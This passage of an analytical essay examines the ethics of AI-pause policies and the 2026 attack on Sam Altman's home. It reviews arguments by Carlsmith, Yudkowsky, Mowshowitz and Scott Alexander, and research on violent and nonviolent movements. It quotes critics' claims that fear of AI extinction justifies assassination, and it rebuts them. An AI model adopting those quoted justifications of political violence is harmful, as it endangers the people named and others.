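The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the distinction matters in itself. In one of his examples, Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. On the way she sees Wilfred, who is badly hurt and will die unless she stops. Many people think it is permissible for her to drive on. In a second case, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and Maria can reach the hospital only by running him over. Most people think this is impermissible, even though she will die if she doesn't do it.

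Carlsmith points out that Wilfred loses the same thing in both cases. Wilfred would not give up anything he values to be left to die rather than killed. If the difference does not matter to Wilfred, Carlsmith finds it hard to see why Maria should have to die for it. Saying that Wilfred is wronged only when she runs him over does not help, because that is the claim that needs explaining. By the same reasoning, a woman who dies of cancer in the twelfth year of a pause loses as much as a woman of the same age who dies in an airstrike.

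Quinn's argument offers a partial answer. Wilfred may not care which way he dies, but while he is alive he has good reason to care whether others are permitted to kill him when it suits their plans. Carlsmith could reply that this is a benefit of living under a rule against killing. He already accepts that there are many practical reasons to keep such rules, including the trust they make possible and the mistakes people make without them. His objection therefore gives governments no new permission to kill, but it does make it harder for them to ignore the people who die during a pause.

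A ban would also actively prevent a rescue, like blocking the ambulance in the earlier comparison. One commenter argued that a factory that gives people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure does not harm the patients. Barnett replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. That comparison fits a ban better than the retiring scientist does, but Barnett's surgeon endangers only the patient. An AI company would be more like a surgeon whose operation had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone in the country, and most people would stop that operation even though the patient would die.

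Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery has a similar weakness, because patients can normally refuse an operation. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they agree. On Quinn's view, this counts heavily against a launch. The company would expose eight billion people to a lethal risk without their consent, while a government that stopped it would mainly keep some of them from getting help.

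Supporters of the billion-death threshold still have to decide which deaths count. If they count everyone AI would have cured, a peaceful ban could exceed the threshold in 15 to 20 years unless the risk of extinction is high, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date. If they count only people killed in enforcing the policy, the ban can last indefinitely, but they then rely on a distinction between killing and letting die that strict consequentialists reject.

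## April 2026: an attack on an AI executive's home and the dispute over violence

In most of the cases so far, a government weighs lives against the risk of extinction. Critics of people who fear AI have long argued that the same reasoning would lead private individuals to violence. In April 2026, some of these critics thought the attack on an AI executive's home had proved them right.

### The attack and the court case

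Early on 10 April, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside the company's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman, and that he went from the house to the headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

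The evidence of a motive comes largely from a document that police say he was carrying. One part had a title that referred to "our impending extinction", according to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), prosecutors said the document also called for killing AI executives and their investors. They charged him with two federal crimes and said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

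California separately charged him with eight crimes, including two counts of attempted murder. One count concerns Altman and the other a security guard who was at the house (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*). The man pleaded not guilty on 5 May. He could be sentenced to between 19 years and life in prison on the state charges (Associated Press, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*).

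His lawyers say that he was suffering from acute psychosis, and one of them called the case "a property crime, at best". At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, a judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but refused to release him. The judge thought him a danger to the public, partly because he had allegedly spent a long time preparing. The latest hearing covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) was on 8 July, and no court had convicted him of anything by then. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which usually means treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August.

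### Does the belief imply violence?

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman once led. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, he called the attack "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". He wrote that the accused had taken part in the online community of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. According to Tan, the accused had also described extinction as "nearly certain" and had called himself a consequentialist in an essay for a college class. Tan blamed the writers who predict extinction, the donors who fund them and the newspapers that print their views. He treated the allegations against the accused as established fact.

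Other critics argued that people who expect AI to cause human extinction should, logically, support violence to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their posts in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One critic wrote that if Altman and other leading figures were likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Several said that people who predicted extinction but condemned violence must be cowards, or must not believe their own predictions. A participant in an earlier LessWrong discussion about why violence against AI labs was taboo had made a milder version of the argument. He thought that if extinction was very likely, anything that prevented or even slowed it was worth pursuing, so it seemed inconsistent for believers not to discuss violence. He said he was not claiming that a call to violence would be right.

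The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The people building superhuman AI will probably kill everyone.
2. It is permissible to use violence against people who would otherwise kill everyone.
3. It is therefore permissible to use violence against the people building superhuman AI.

Most critics reject the conclusion, and want believers either to accept it or to give up the first step. But the second step is much too broad. Even in ordinary self-defence, a person may use force only if it is necessary and has some prospect of stopping the attack. Someone can believe that an AI company will kill everyone without believing that hurting its chief executive would save anyone.

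By the critics' reasoning, anyone who believes that superhuman AI would cure most diseases, and that a long pause could therefore lead to a billion deaths (see the calculation in the previous section), would also have to approve of attacks on people who campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI have called such campaigners murderers and even called for violence against them. The critics presumably don't think that everyone who hopes for medical breakthroughs secretly endorses such violence.

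Tan's claim about causes is harder to dismiss, because a bad argument can still lead to violence. If ten million people came to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, and one in five million of them turned violent, there would be two attackers, even though nearly all the others had drawn the right conclusion. The same is true of most high-stakes beliefs. Millions of Americans think abortion kills a child, and almost none of them have hurt anyone, but extremists have murdered at least 11 people in attacks on abortion providers since 1993.

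Not all of Tan's other evidence supports him. He mentions a shooting at an Indianapolis city councillor's home, where the attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". People oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise and the cost of electricity, and Tan gives no evidence that this attacker was worried about extinction. The accused in San Francisco did write about extinction, but if he was psychotic, it is hard to know how much the arguments contributed. Mowshowitz understood that the accused had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server, none explicitly calling for violence, and was not formally part of the organisation. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

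### What people may say about the danger

Some critics concluded that people should stop saying that AI might end humanity. Mowshowitz thinks this would prevent the public from discussing whether the claim is true, but he agrees with Tan that some of the language is dangerous. He wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He thinks campaigners who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI may still say so.

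He describes this as the difference between assigning blame and describing cause and effect. The word "murder" fills part of a gap in the critics' argument, because most people think it is right to use force against a murderer who is about to kill. Someone who hears that a company is committing murder may therefore feel entitled to defend the victims. Tan quotes the protest group Stop AI, which said it was trying to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone". Saying that the company is making a catastrophic mistake conveys the same danger but suggests much less about who deserves to be hurt.

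In a blog post that Fox LA quotes, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that unlawful violence could not remove the danger from superhuman AI, however large that danger was.

Yudkowsky thinks people should usually be free to buy a product that endangers only customers who understand the risk. If it also harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make different rules and people can choose where to live. But he argues that superhuman AI built in Iceland would kill people in California as easily as AI built next door, so a ban has to apply everywhere, and no individual can impose one. Even the head of a leading laboratory couldn't stop the work. Yudkowsky wrote that if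 Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him.

He gave the example of a parent who kills puppies because their child may have terminal cancer. It makes no difference whether the parent is 10 percent or 99.9 percent sure of the diagnosis, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. A commenter thought this example would not persuade the people who most needed to hear it. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, and an attacker may think that removing him would at least gain time. The commenter suggested the example of a parent who kills smokers in the hope of protecting a daughter from cancer. This is a better comparison because smoking does cause cancer, but the killings would still not help her.

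Yudkowsky also compared the fear of AI with the fear of nuclear war after 1945. People who expected nuclear weapons to spread did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere. They spent years building an international system to limit the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite their hostility. Bertrand Russell shared the fear and wanted the West to threaten war, yet nobody called him insincere for not attacking uranium companies. He too wanted governments to make the threat.

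Yudkowsky addressed another argument to young people who might be tempted by their opponents' taunts. He observed that some supporters of faster AI were daring believers in AI's dangers to turn violent. He argued that these supporters would be afraid to encourage violence if they thought it would hurt the AI industry more than it would help them politically. The warning is sensible, but it is weak evidence about what violence would achieve, because people who post taunts may not have thought about the consequences at all.

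### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky says plainly that the treaty he supports would also depend on force. He defends this on the grounds that people can predict the force of a well-run state and avoid it. A citizen knows that if she pays her taxes, nobody will shoot her for not paying them. The law may still be unjust, as in his example of a peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest, but the peasant at least knows how to stay safe.

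He also applies this to countries. In his North Korean example, the United States and China would first tell North Korea that they were terrified and would destroy its data centre unless North Korea shut it down. He wants the message to be blunt because, as he said in 2023, unclear threats can start wars. This time he cites Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939. He suggests that Hitler read British diplomatic messages himself, without professional diplomats to interpret them, and so mistook their politeness for weakness.

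A commenter pointed out that Hitler did take advice from his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. Ribbentrop had convinced himself that the British were bluffing, and he made sure Hitler saw translations from British newspapers that favoured appeasement. Britain had publicly promised in March 1939 to support Poland. A clearly worded warning may therefore not be enough, because a dictator's advisers can hide or reinterpret it if they don't want him to believe it. North Korea's leader could easily be in the same position.

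Predictability also doesn't fully distinguish a government from a terrorist group. A terrorist group could announce that it would attack anyone who kept building advanced AI, and no one else. The people it threatened could then predict the violence and avoid it by resigning. A protection racket works similarly, since a shopkeeper who pays is usually safe.

Yudkowsky can answer this because he also says that force should come from a short list of known sources. If one group may enforce its own rule against AI research, other groups may enforce theirs against doctors who perform abortions, scientists who experiment on animals, or people who campaign for a pause. Nobody could keep track of all these rules, and some would conflict. This is a good reason to leave force to governments in countries where they work reasonably well, but it offers less guidance on what people may do where the government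 itself is the danger.

Several commenters pressed him on that. The reader in Russia mentioned in the first section said he had found the distinction surprisingly unintuitive, and realised a day later that this was because of where he lived. He wondered how a ban on superhuman AI would work in a country where officials can prosecute almost anyone. But he pointed out that the Russian government had recently ordered technology companies to block customers who used software to avoid censorship, and that the companies had started to comply. A government that ignores legal rights might therefore enforce a ban quite effectively, although its citizens would have no protection from abuse of the powers it gained.

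Another asked what people should do if technology companies used their money to stop governments from acting, and whether any principle made violence by private people always wrong. The reply was that a violent movement would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, along with those of any other country that protected its AI industry, which would be much harder than winning the legislative battle. That supports Yudkowsky's practical argument but doesn't answer the question about principle.

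### Whether delay would help

Yudkowsky's practical argument is strongest against the idea that one act of violence could stop AI, and less complete against the hope of only slowing it down. He accepts that stopping some of the research would gain a little time. A commenter defending lawful local efforts, such as a state's ban on new data centres, pointed out that even a few extra months might give governments time to agree on a treaty or researchers time to make AI safer.

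Whether a delay is worth having depends on how people obtain it. A local law can build support for a national one, and a national law can make a treaty easier. Another commenter replied that violence makes it harder to form the coalition a treaty would need.

Suppose that an attack would delay extinction by a month, which is a generous assumption if the company simply appoints someone else. Everyone alive would gain a month of life. A treaty that prevented extinction would give them about 40 years each on average, or 480 months. The attack would therefore lose more life than it saved if it reduced the chance of such a treaty by more than 1 in 480, or about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could measure such a small change beforehand, but it could easily happen if a few governments decided that the people asking for a treaty were dangerous, or if companies moved their work into secret military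 sites that were harder for inspectors to reach.

This argument would not persuade someone who thought a treaty had no chance. Yudkowsky is very pessimistic himself and wrote in 2023 that he expected everyone to die. If the case against violence rests only on its effects, the people with the least hope have the least reason to accept it, and they may also be the most likely to act.

### What if it worked?

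Tan made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's reply to a journalist who had asked why he wasn't attacking data centres himself. Yudkowsky asked whether a headline about such an attack would make the journalist think AI had been stopped. If not, he said, the journalist already knew it wouldn't work. Tan noticed that Yudkowsky had not said violence was wrong, and concluded that "his restraint is strategic, not moral".

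This is a fair description of that answer, but a less fair one of Yudkowsky's views. When people on Twitter asked whether he would support terrorism that worked, he denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay on ends and means, which rules out murder even when it would achieve its aim. But *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* puts little emphasis on this moral objection. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people who fear extinction may refuse violence because they are moral, but said that some readers would find this unconvincing, whereas the argument that violence would not work "answers for all".

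Mowshowitz takes a firmer line, saying that political violence is never acceptable and "would be immoral even if it were effective". The only force he allows is what a state uses to enforce the law. He also defends people who mainly argue that violence would fail, because he thinks nearly everybody already agrees that it is immoral, while the reasons it would fail need explaining. He compares critics who demand a further promise to someone who asks a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and is upset at having had to ask.

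The demand is more reasonable than he suggests. Most people never have to say what they would do if murder worked, because they don't believe that anyone is about to kill eight billion people. Those who do believe it face a greater temptation to violence, so their neighbours have good reason to ask what is holding them back. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that a long argument about consequences makes listeners uneasy because they cannot check every step and suspect that a person who reasons this way might one day justify something terrible. The commenter tentatively suggested that terrorism is still wrong because people need to be able to trust one another, especially when the world seems to be ending.

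Mowshowitz's essay states that violence is wrong without explaining why. The older arguments for a ban on killing the innocent do not easily settle the question. Someone who believes that an AI executive is about to cause everyone's death could claim that the executive, however good his intentions, is not innocent in Elizabeth Anscombe's sense of "not harming". Thomas Nagel's rule that hostility must be directed at the source of a threat is open to the same argument. Both would protect a security guard or a neighbour much more clearly than the executive.

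Anscombe closed this gap with a separate rule that private individuals may not set out to kill even an attacker. That rule concerns who has the authority to kill, so it doesn't depend on whether the victim is dangerous. It also explains how somebody could condemn the attack on Altman's home absolutely and still support a treaty that governments would enforce. People who reject her view of self-defence can reach a similar conclusion from more ordinary limits on when force is allowed. An executive at home in the middle of the night is not in the act of killing anyone, and there are peaceful ways to oppose his company.

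### Evidence on violent and nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky wrote that "statistics show that civil movements with nonviolent doctrines are more successful", especially in countries with functioning police. He did not cite the statistics, and several commenters asked what they were.

The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a country. It included nonviolent campaigns only if they had at least 1,000 participants. The nonviolent campaigns achieved their main goals 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan thought this was mainly because peaceful campaigns attract more people. An average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, roughly four times as many as a violent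 one. When many ordinary people join, soldiers and officials are more likely to know some of them and to change sides.

The comparison could be misleading if people choose peaceful methods when they already have a good chance of winning. Suppose violence has no effect on success, and any campaign has a 60 percent chance against a weak government and a 20 percent chance against a strong one. If 80 percent of nonviolent campaigns face weak governments, 52 percent of them will succeed. If only 15 percent of violent campaigns face weak governments, 26 percent of them will succeed. These invented figures produce almost the same success rates as the real data. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for such differences, including how democratic and powerful each government was, and nonviolent campaigns still did better, but no one can allow for everything that led a movement to take up arms.

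Other critics object to dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent, because many movements that researchers classify as nonviolent included riots. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, 2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries and found that riots were associated with moves towards political freedom between 1990 and 2004. Peaceful campaigns may therefore have an advantage over armed ones but not over every form of disorder. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about a third of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8 percent of violent ones.

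None of these campaigns closely resembles an attempt to ban a technology, and a lone attack is neither a mass protest nor an armed rebellion. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) is closer in one respect, because it examined 28 groups that the United States had listed as terrorist organisations. They had 42 policy goals between them and achieved three. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst. But Abrahms did not compare these groups with peaceful ones that had the same goals, and they would probably have failed to achieve some of their goals, such as destroying a state, whatever methods they used.

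### How violence affects public support

For a movement that needs a treaty, the effect of violence on public opinion may matter more than these success rates. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Nima Orazani and colleagues, 2021) combines the results of experiments on this effect. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read about a movement that uses either peaceful or violent methods, then ask how much they support it. Overall, people supported the peaceful movements more.

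Random assignment removes the problem that affects historical comparisons, because the two groups of readers differ only by chance. But participants respond immediately to a short description of a conflict that usually doesn't affect them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research on protests, said that the result was statistically very strong but that he wasn't sure how well it applied outside the laboratory. He was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire.

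Another commenter thought these figures deserved less confidence. He argued that researchers may miss some successful violent movements, because such a movement can frighten people into not calling it violent or rewrite the history afterwards. He also suspected that academics would be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violent protest works. He cited the Weathermen, an American group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s, as an example of violence succeeding, because some of its members later got university jobs. Someone replied that members' careers are weak evidence of whether a group achieved its aims. The Weathermen failed in their aim of bringing down the American government.

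Studies of real protests have found effects in both directions. Omar Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared American counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s with counties farther away. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote nearby by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, Wasow estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to win Richard Nixon the election. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019), in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, found that local support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Both studies concern large crowds with grievances that many local people shared, so they are only a rough guide to how the public would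 react to a planned attempt to kill someone.

A sceptical commenter suggested that a movement could keep the public's sympathy if a large official wing disowned the violence. There is some experimental support for this from Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg's *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two experiments with 2,772 people, they found that a group with extreme tactics could make a moderate group in the same movement look more reasonable by comparison. But when Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined large past nonviolent campaigns that had an armed movement alongside them, they found no consistent benefit, and the armed movements tended to reduce participation in the peaceful ones.

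Yudkowsky thinks society is right to penalise a movement that seems to benefit from violence, even if its leaders condemn it. Otherwise a leader could secretly send out assassins, publicly disown them and gain from both. But he thinks the penalty can go too far. If one disturbed person's crime discredits everyone who shares his fears, their opponents have a reason to provoke such a crime, and he believes some of them had been trying to.

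## Since spring 2026: attempts to say what a strict prohibition forbids

Zvi Mowshowitz condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home by saying that political violence would be immoral even if it worked. People who want a rule this strict still have to decide whether it forbids only murder by private citizens or also an airstrike that risks a nuclear war.

In spring 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *What Deontological Bars?*, which discussed people who try to bring about good results except where a firm rule forbids it, a view he called constraint consequentialism. He took the rule against killing for granted and tried to work out what other rules there are and where they come from. He asked because of a disagreement among people who fear superhuman AI. Some work with the AI companies they consider least reckless, others campaign to pause or ban the research, and each group worried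 that the other was breaking a rule. Supporting a company whose product has an 80 percent chance of taking over the world seems wrong, even if a rival's product has a 90 percent chance of ending it. But a mass campaign can attract violent people whom its organisers cannot control.

### Three tests for a firm rule

Alexander began with a test from Immanuel Kant, which is to act as if the rule behind your action would become a law for everyone. The test rightly forbids assassination, since no country could survive constant attempts on its leaders. But it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, because war would end if every country did so. That is absurd, since Ukraine would face disaster if it disarmed alone. Most moral choices are like Ukraine's, because the person choosing does not control what everyone else does.

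A defender of the test could say that Ukraine's real rule is to keep an army while its neighbours are hostile, which every country could safely follow. But an assassin could likewise say that his rule is to kill a leader only when this will solve the problem, which would do little harm if everyone followed it correctly. In practice many people would try to follow it and get it wrong, so a fair test has to be based on what would happen if everyone tried to follow the rule.

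Alexander's next version of the prohibition was that no one should be the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies, but creating the only army in an unarmed world would be wrong. Assassination stays forbidden because it is rare and governments punish it. He saw that people who wanted an exception would look for signs that the norm had collapsed. He did not think that the several attempts on Donald Trump's life, or even a successful one, would entitle Republicans to retaliate in kind. But he had no precise way to tell when a norm had stopped working, and thought it might take common sense.

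He rejected this version after considering a case of online misinformation. He asked whether he could exaggerate the merits of a very effective charity on his blog so that readers would give it more money. No working norm prevents mild exaggeration online, so he would not be the first to break one, but he still thought he shouldn't do it.

Alexander's final version forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed in a way that makes anyone who keeps it lose to an enemy who doesn't. Ukraine qualifies for the exception because keeping the norm would leave it defenceless against an armed neighbour. The blogger does not, because other writers' exaggerations are not directed at him and he can stay honest without automatically losing. He might still lose subscribers to less scrupulous rivals, but Alexander thought a 10 percent loss would be too small to justify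 lying. He couldn't say what loss would be large enough, and he wasn't sure that any number would make lying permissible. Anthony Ellis had made much the same complaint about threshold deontology.

The final version also seems to permit helping the least reckless AI company, because tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies and any norm against supporting them has broken down. But the same reasoning would permit someone to become a concentration camp guard because he expected to be 10 percent less brutal than his colleagues. Alexander thought that ruling this out would require a person to act as if everyone would follow his rule even when he knows they won't, which would again imply that Ukraine must disarm. He concluded, without much confidence, that neither group was currently breaking a rule.

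### The tests and a policy that kills

Alexander did not apply his tests to large-scale killing, so the next table extends them, and he might not agree with its answers. Its columns cover a private citizen who kills AI researchers, treaty states that bomb a foreign data centre and expect few deaths, and treaty states that adopt a policy they expect to kill hundreds of millions.

| Test | Lone killer | Strike with few expected deaths | Policy with hundreds of millions of expected deaths |
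|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if everyone would follow your rule | forbids it | may allow it, if many states must agree first | forbids it |
| Don't be the first to break a working norm | forbids it | probably allows it | forbids it |
| Break a norm only to avoid losing to someone who breaks it | forbids it, on a strict reading | unclear | gives no excuse for killing bystanders |

The lone killer's rule is that anyone convinced that other people are about to destroy humanity may kill them. Some people believe this about AI researchers, and others might believe it about virologists or the officials in charge of nuclear weapons, so none of these groups would be safe if everyone followed the rule. States could follow a stricter rule and use force only after most governments have agreed on a limit and diplomacy has failed. Few causes would ever win that much agreement, so this rule would be less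 dangerous for other groups of states to copy.

Some politicians have begun to seek an agreement of this sort. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti describes a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. It would ban superhuman AI in Britain and require the government to promote an international ban. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for such laws, also wants the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" the technology everywhere. Whether other countries could safely copy that policy depends on what the allies are prepared to do to a country that refuses.

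The policy that kills hundreds of millions fails the first test because the billion threshold applies to each policy separately. If other governments adopted the same limit for policies against engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and every other possible cause of extinction, eight policies could each kill slightly fewer than a billion people and together kill nearly everyone alive. A supporter could set a single limit for all such policies combined, but would then have to decide which danger to prioritize.

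The norm against private political murder works fairly well, since nearly everyone obeys it and the police pursue those who don't. Neither the attack on Altman's home nor the attempts on Trump's life abolished it. If treaty states bombed a data centre, there would be precedents in airstrikes against feared weapons programmes, such as Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. But no government has ever carried out a policy that it expected to kill hundreds of millions of people, so the second test forbids such a policy. A single breach could weaken this protection, because the next alliance to consider killing on that scale could argue that the norm had stopped working.

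Alexander's final version is the hardest to apply. A man who plans to kill a researcher could say that he is keeping the rules while the AI companies break them. But Ukraine and its enemy both keep armies, whereas AI companies are not murdering their opponents. In the man's view, the companies break the norm against building superhuman AI, so the matching response would be to build it himself. On this reading, the test gives him no excuse to kill anyone. It does give the companies an excuse to race, and they already defend their work in much this way, by saying that less careful rivals would otherwise get there first.

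Treaty states have a similar problem. If they have closed their own projects and another country opens one, they may lose everything by keeping a norm that somebody else is breaking. A matching response would let them restart their projects, which would be useless if any superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone. The test can excuse an airstrike only if one kind of breach can justify another. Shapira accepts force as a last resort against an egregious violation, and says that rogue actors who break the treaty would bring the consequences on themselves. This is plausible for the government that ordered the data centre. But if the strike led to a nuclear war, most of the people who starved afterwards would live in countries that had committed no breach. Supporters of the strike would have to defend those deaths in some other way, perhaps as a side effect proportionate to the danger.

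Alexander's doubt about how large a loss must be to justify an exception is also more serious here than in the case of the blog. A 10 percent drop in subscribers may be too little to excuse a lie. But extinction is about as large as a loss can be, so someone who expects it will think he has met the standard, wherever others set it.

### Whether the actor's beliefs matter

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander by a writer who posts as TFD, argues that these tests leave out what the person acting believes. People object to working for a leading AI company because they think its products might cause human extinction, and would not object if the company used AI to help puppies. TFD therefore thinks the rule applies only to employees who also believe the products might cause extinction. An employee who sincerely thinks the work is safe may be badly mistaken,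 but his critics should argue with him about the danger rather than accuse him of breaking a rule. TFD adds that a person can break the rule without realising that it forbids what he is doing, as long as he believes the facts that make it wrong.

People judge many ordinary acts this way. A guest who smashes a glass on purpose has wronged the host in a way that a guest who drops one has not. If two people make the same false statement and only one knows it is false, only that person has lied.

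One worry is that a rule based on belief would let someone kill if he is certain of doom and believes that killing will save everybody. Whether it would depends on which of his beliefs count. If the rule forbids knowingly killing innocent people, he breaks it as soon as he kills somebody he knows to be innocent, whatever he predicts about AI. But TFD moved away from such a simple rule in the comments on *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*. One commenter had praised "thou shalt not kill" because it is short enough for a whole community to follow. TFD replied that people do not treat the commandment as absolute, since they drive cars knowing that driving sometimes kills. According to TFD, they mean "thou shalt not murder", where murder is intentional killing without a justification such as proportionate self-defence.

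Once the rule mentions justification, what it forbids depends on the forecast again. A man who is certain that an AI executive is about to kill everyone may sincerely think he is defending humanity, so the rule would not protect the executive from the person most likely to attack him.

One way to repair the rule is to require the belief to be reasonable as well as sincere, as American courts usually do when somebody claims self-defence. That would exclude anyone whose belief rests on flimsy evidence. It helps less when experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more, because someone can say that he trusts the higher ones.

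Another commenter made the more basic objection that people adopt a firm rule to override their own calculations, so it must bind them even when they believe it is wrong in a particular case. If it lapsed whenever someone became convinced that breaking it was for the best, it would restrain only people who had no wish to break it. The commenter also thought that a shared rule helps people with different beliefs and values coordinate, and that someone whose views change enough should be thought of as leaving the group that keeps it. On this view, a government that came to accept mass killing would have given up its claim to be trusted by the rest of the group, even if it had good reasons.

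TFD also leaves it unclear whether a person must intend harm to break the rule or only expect it. The AI employee breaks it if he believes his company has a fairly high chance of causing great harm, even if he hopes it won't. The campaigner, at least at first, has to intend something dishonest or extreme. A leader who orders a strike that may start a nuclear war doesn't intend anyone to starve, so a rule against intended killing would not stop him. A rule against knowingly running a high risk would stop him, unless he had persuaded himself that no war would follow. That rule would therefore give him a reason to avoid looking closely at the risk.

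The same thing happens inside AI companies. According to Miotti, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building superhuman AI "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". If Coxon is right about them, the engineers who worry most are breaking TFD's rule, while a colleague who has never thought about the danger can do the same work without breaking it.

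Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might deliberately risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Their reasoning would share much with the longtermist case for accepting a billion deaths. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, contrasts Silicon Valley's promised utopia with the prospect of a disaster too large to understand. If high enough stakes suspend the rule against killing, people who believe in the utopia can claim the exception as easily as people who fear the disaster.

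### If the person who obeys was right

Suppose the forecast is correct, the killing would have worked, and humanity dies out because somebody obeyed the rule. How a defender of the rule should respond depends on whether the prohibition is a moral absolute, a commitment people adopt because they misjudge such cases, or only a norm against publicly recommending such a trade.

Someone who believes in a moral absolute, as Elizabeth Anscombe did, would still say the killing was wrong. She never claimed that killing the innocent was useless, so learning that it would have worked does not make it permissible. The extinction was caused by the people who built the AI, not by the person who refused to kill. The difficulty is that his refusal spares the intended victims only until the AI kills them along with everybody else.

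Courts have sometimes accepted this result on a small scale. In 1884 two English sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy while adrift in a lifeboat. The jury found that the men would probably have starved otherwise, and that the boy, who was weaker, would probably have died first. The judges still convicted both of murder. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison, which suggests that people can hold firmly to the rule and still find it hard to blame someone who breaks it in such conditions.

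Alexander explained the prohibition as a safeguard against misjudgement, and he considered what it requires of someone who is right. He imagined a brilliant forecaster who correctly sees that one particular assassination would lead to an orderly succession by a better ruler. Far more people think they can foresee this than really can, so the forecaster should suspect that he is deceiving himself. Alexander thought he should obey the rule even if he isn't, because a clear rule can last only if everyone refuses to act on such foresight, including the few who have it. A defender of the safeguard has to admit in hindsight that obedience led to a worse result in this case, but can say that the forecaster chose well given what he could know. Similarly, a surgeon is right to refuse to operate while drunk, even if he loses a patient whom he would in fact have saved.

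The comparison with the surgeon's rule is weaker for extinction because humanity would have no later cases in which to make up the loss, whereas the surgeon's rule saves more patients than it loses over a career. A defender can reply that the prohibition should be judged across everyone who might conclude that breaking it is justified, most of whom would be wrong. This is convincing as long as nobody can tell which of them is right. If a forecast of AI catastrophe became as easy to check as an asteroid's path, the prohibition would lose much of its justification as a safeguard, but its justification as a moral absolute would be unaffected.

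The safeguard still applies to people who are nearly certain of extinction. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that a rise in the risk from 98 to 99 percent would still be catastrophic, because it would halve the chance of survival and cause an average of 82 million more deaths, even counting only people now alive. The essay suggests several ways violence could raise the risk. For example, AI companies might shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, and cautious researchers might avoid a field that people associated with violence, leaving the work to colleagues who mind risk less. This argument partly answers the worry that people without hope have no practical reason to refrain from violence. It would not persuade someone who puts the risk at exactly 100 percent, but no evidence about a technology that nobody has built could justify that figure.

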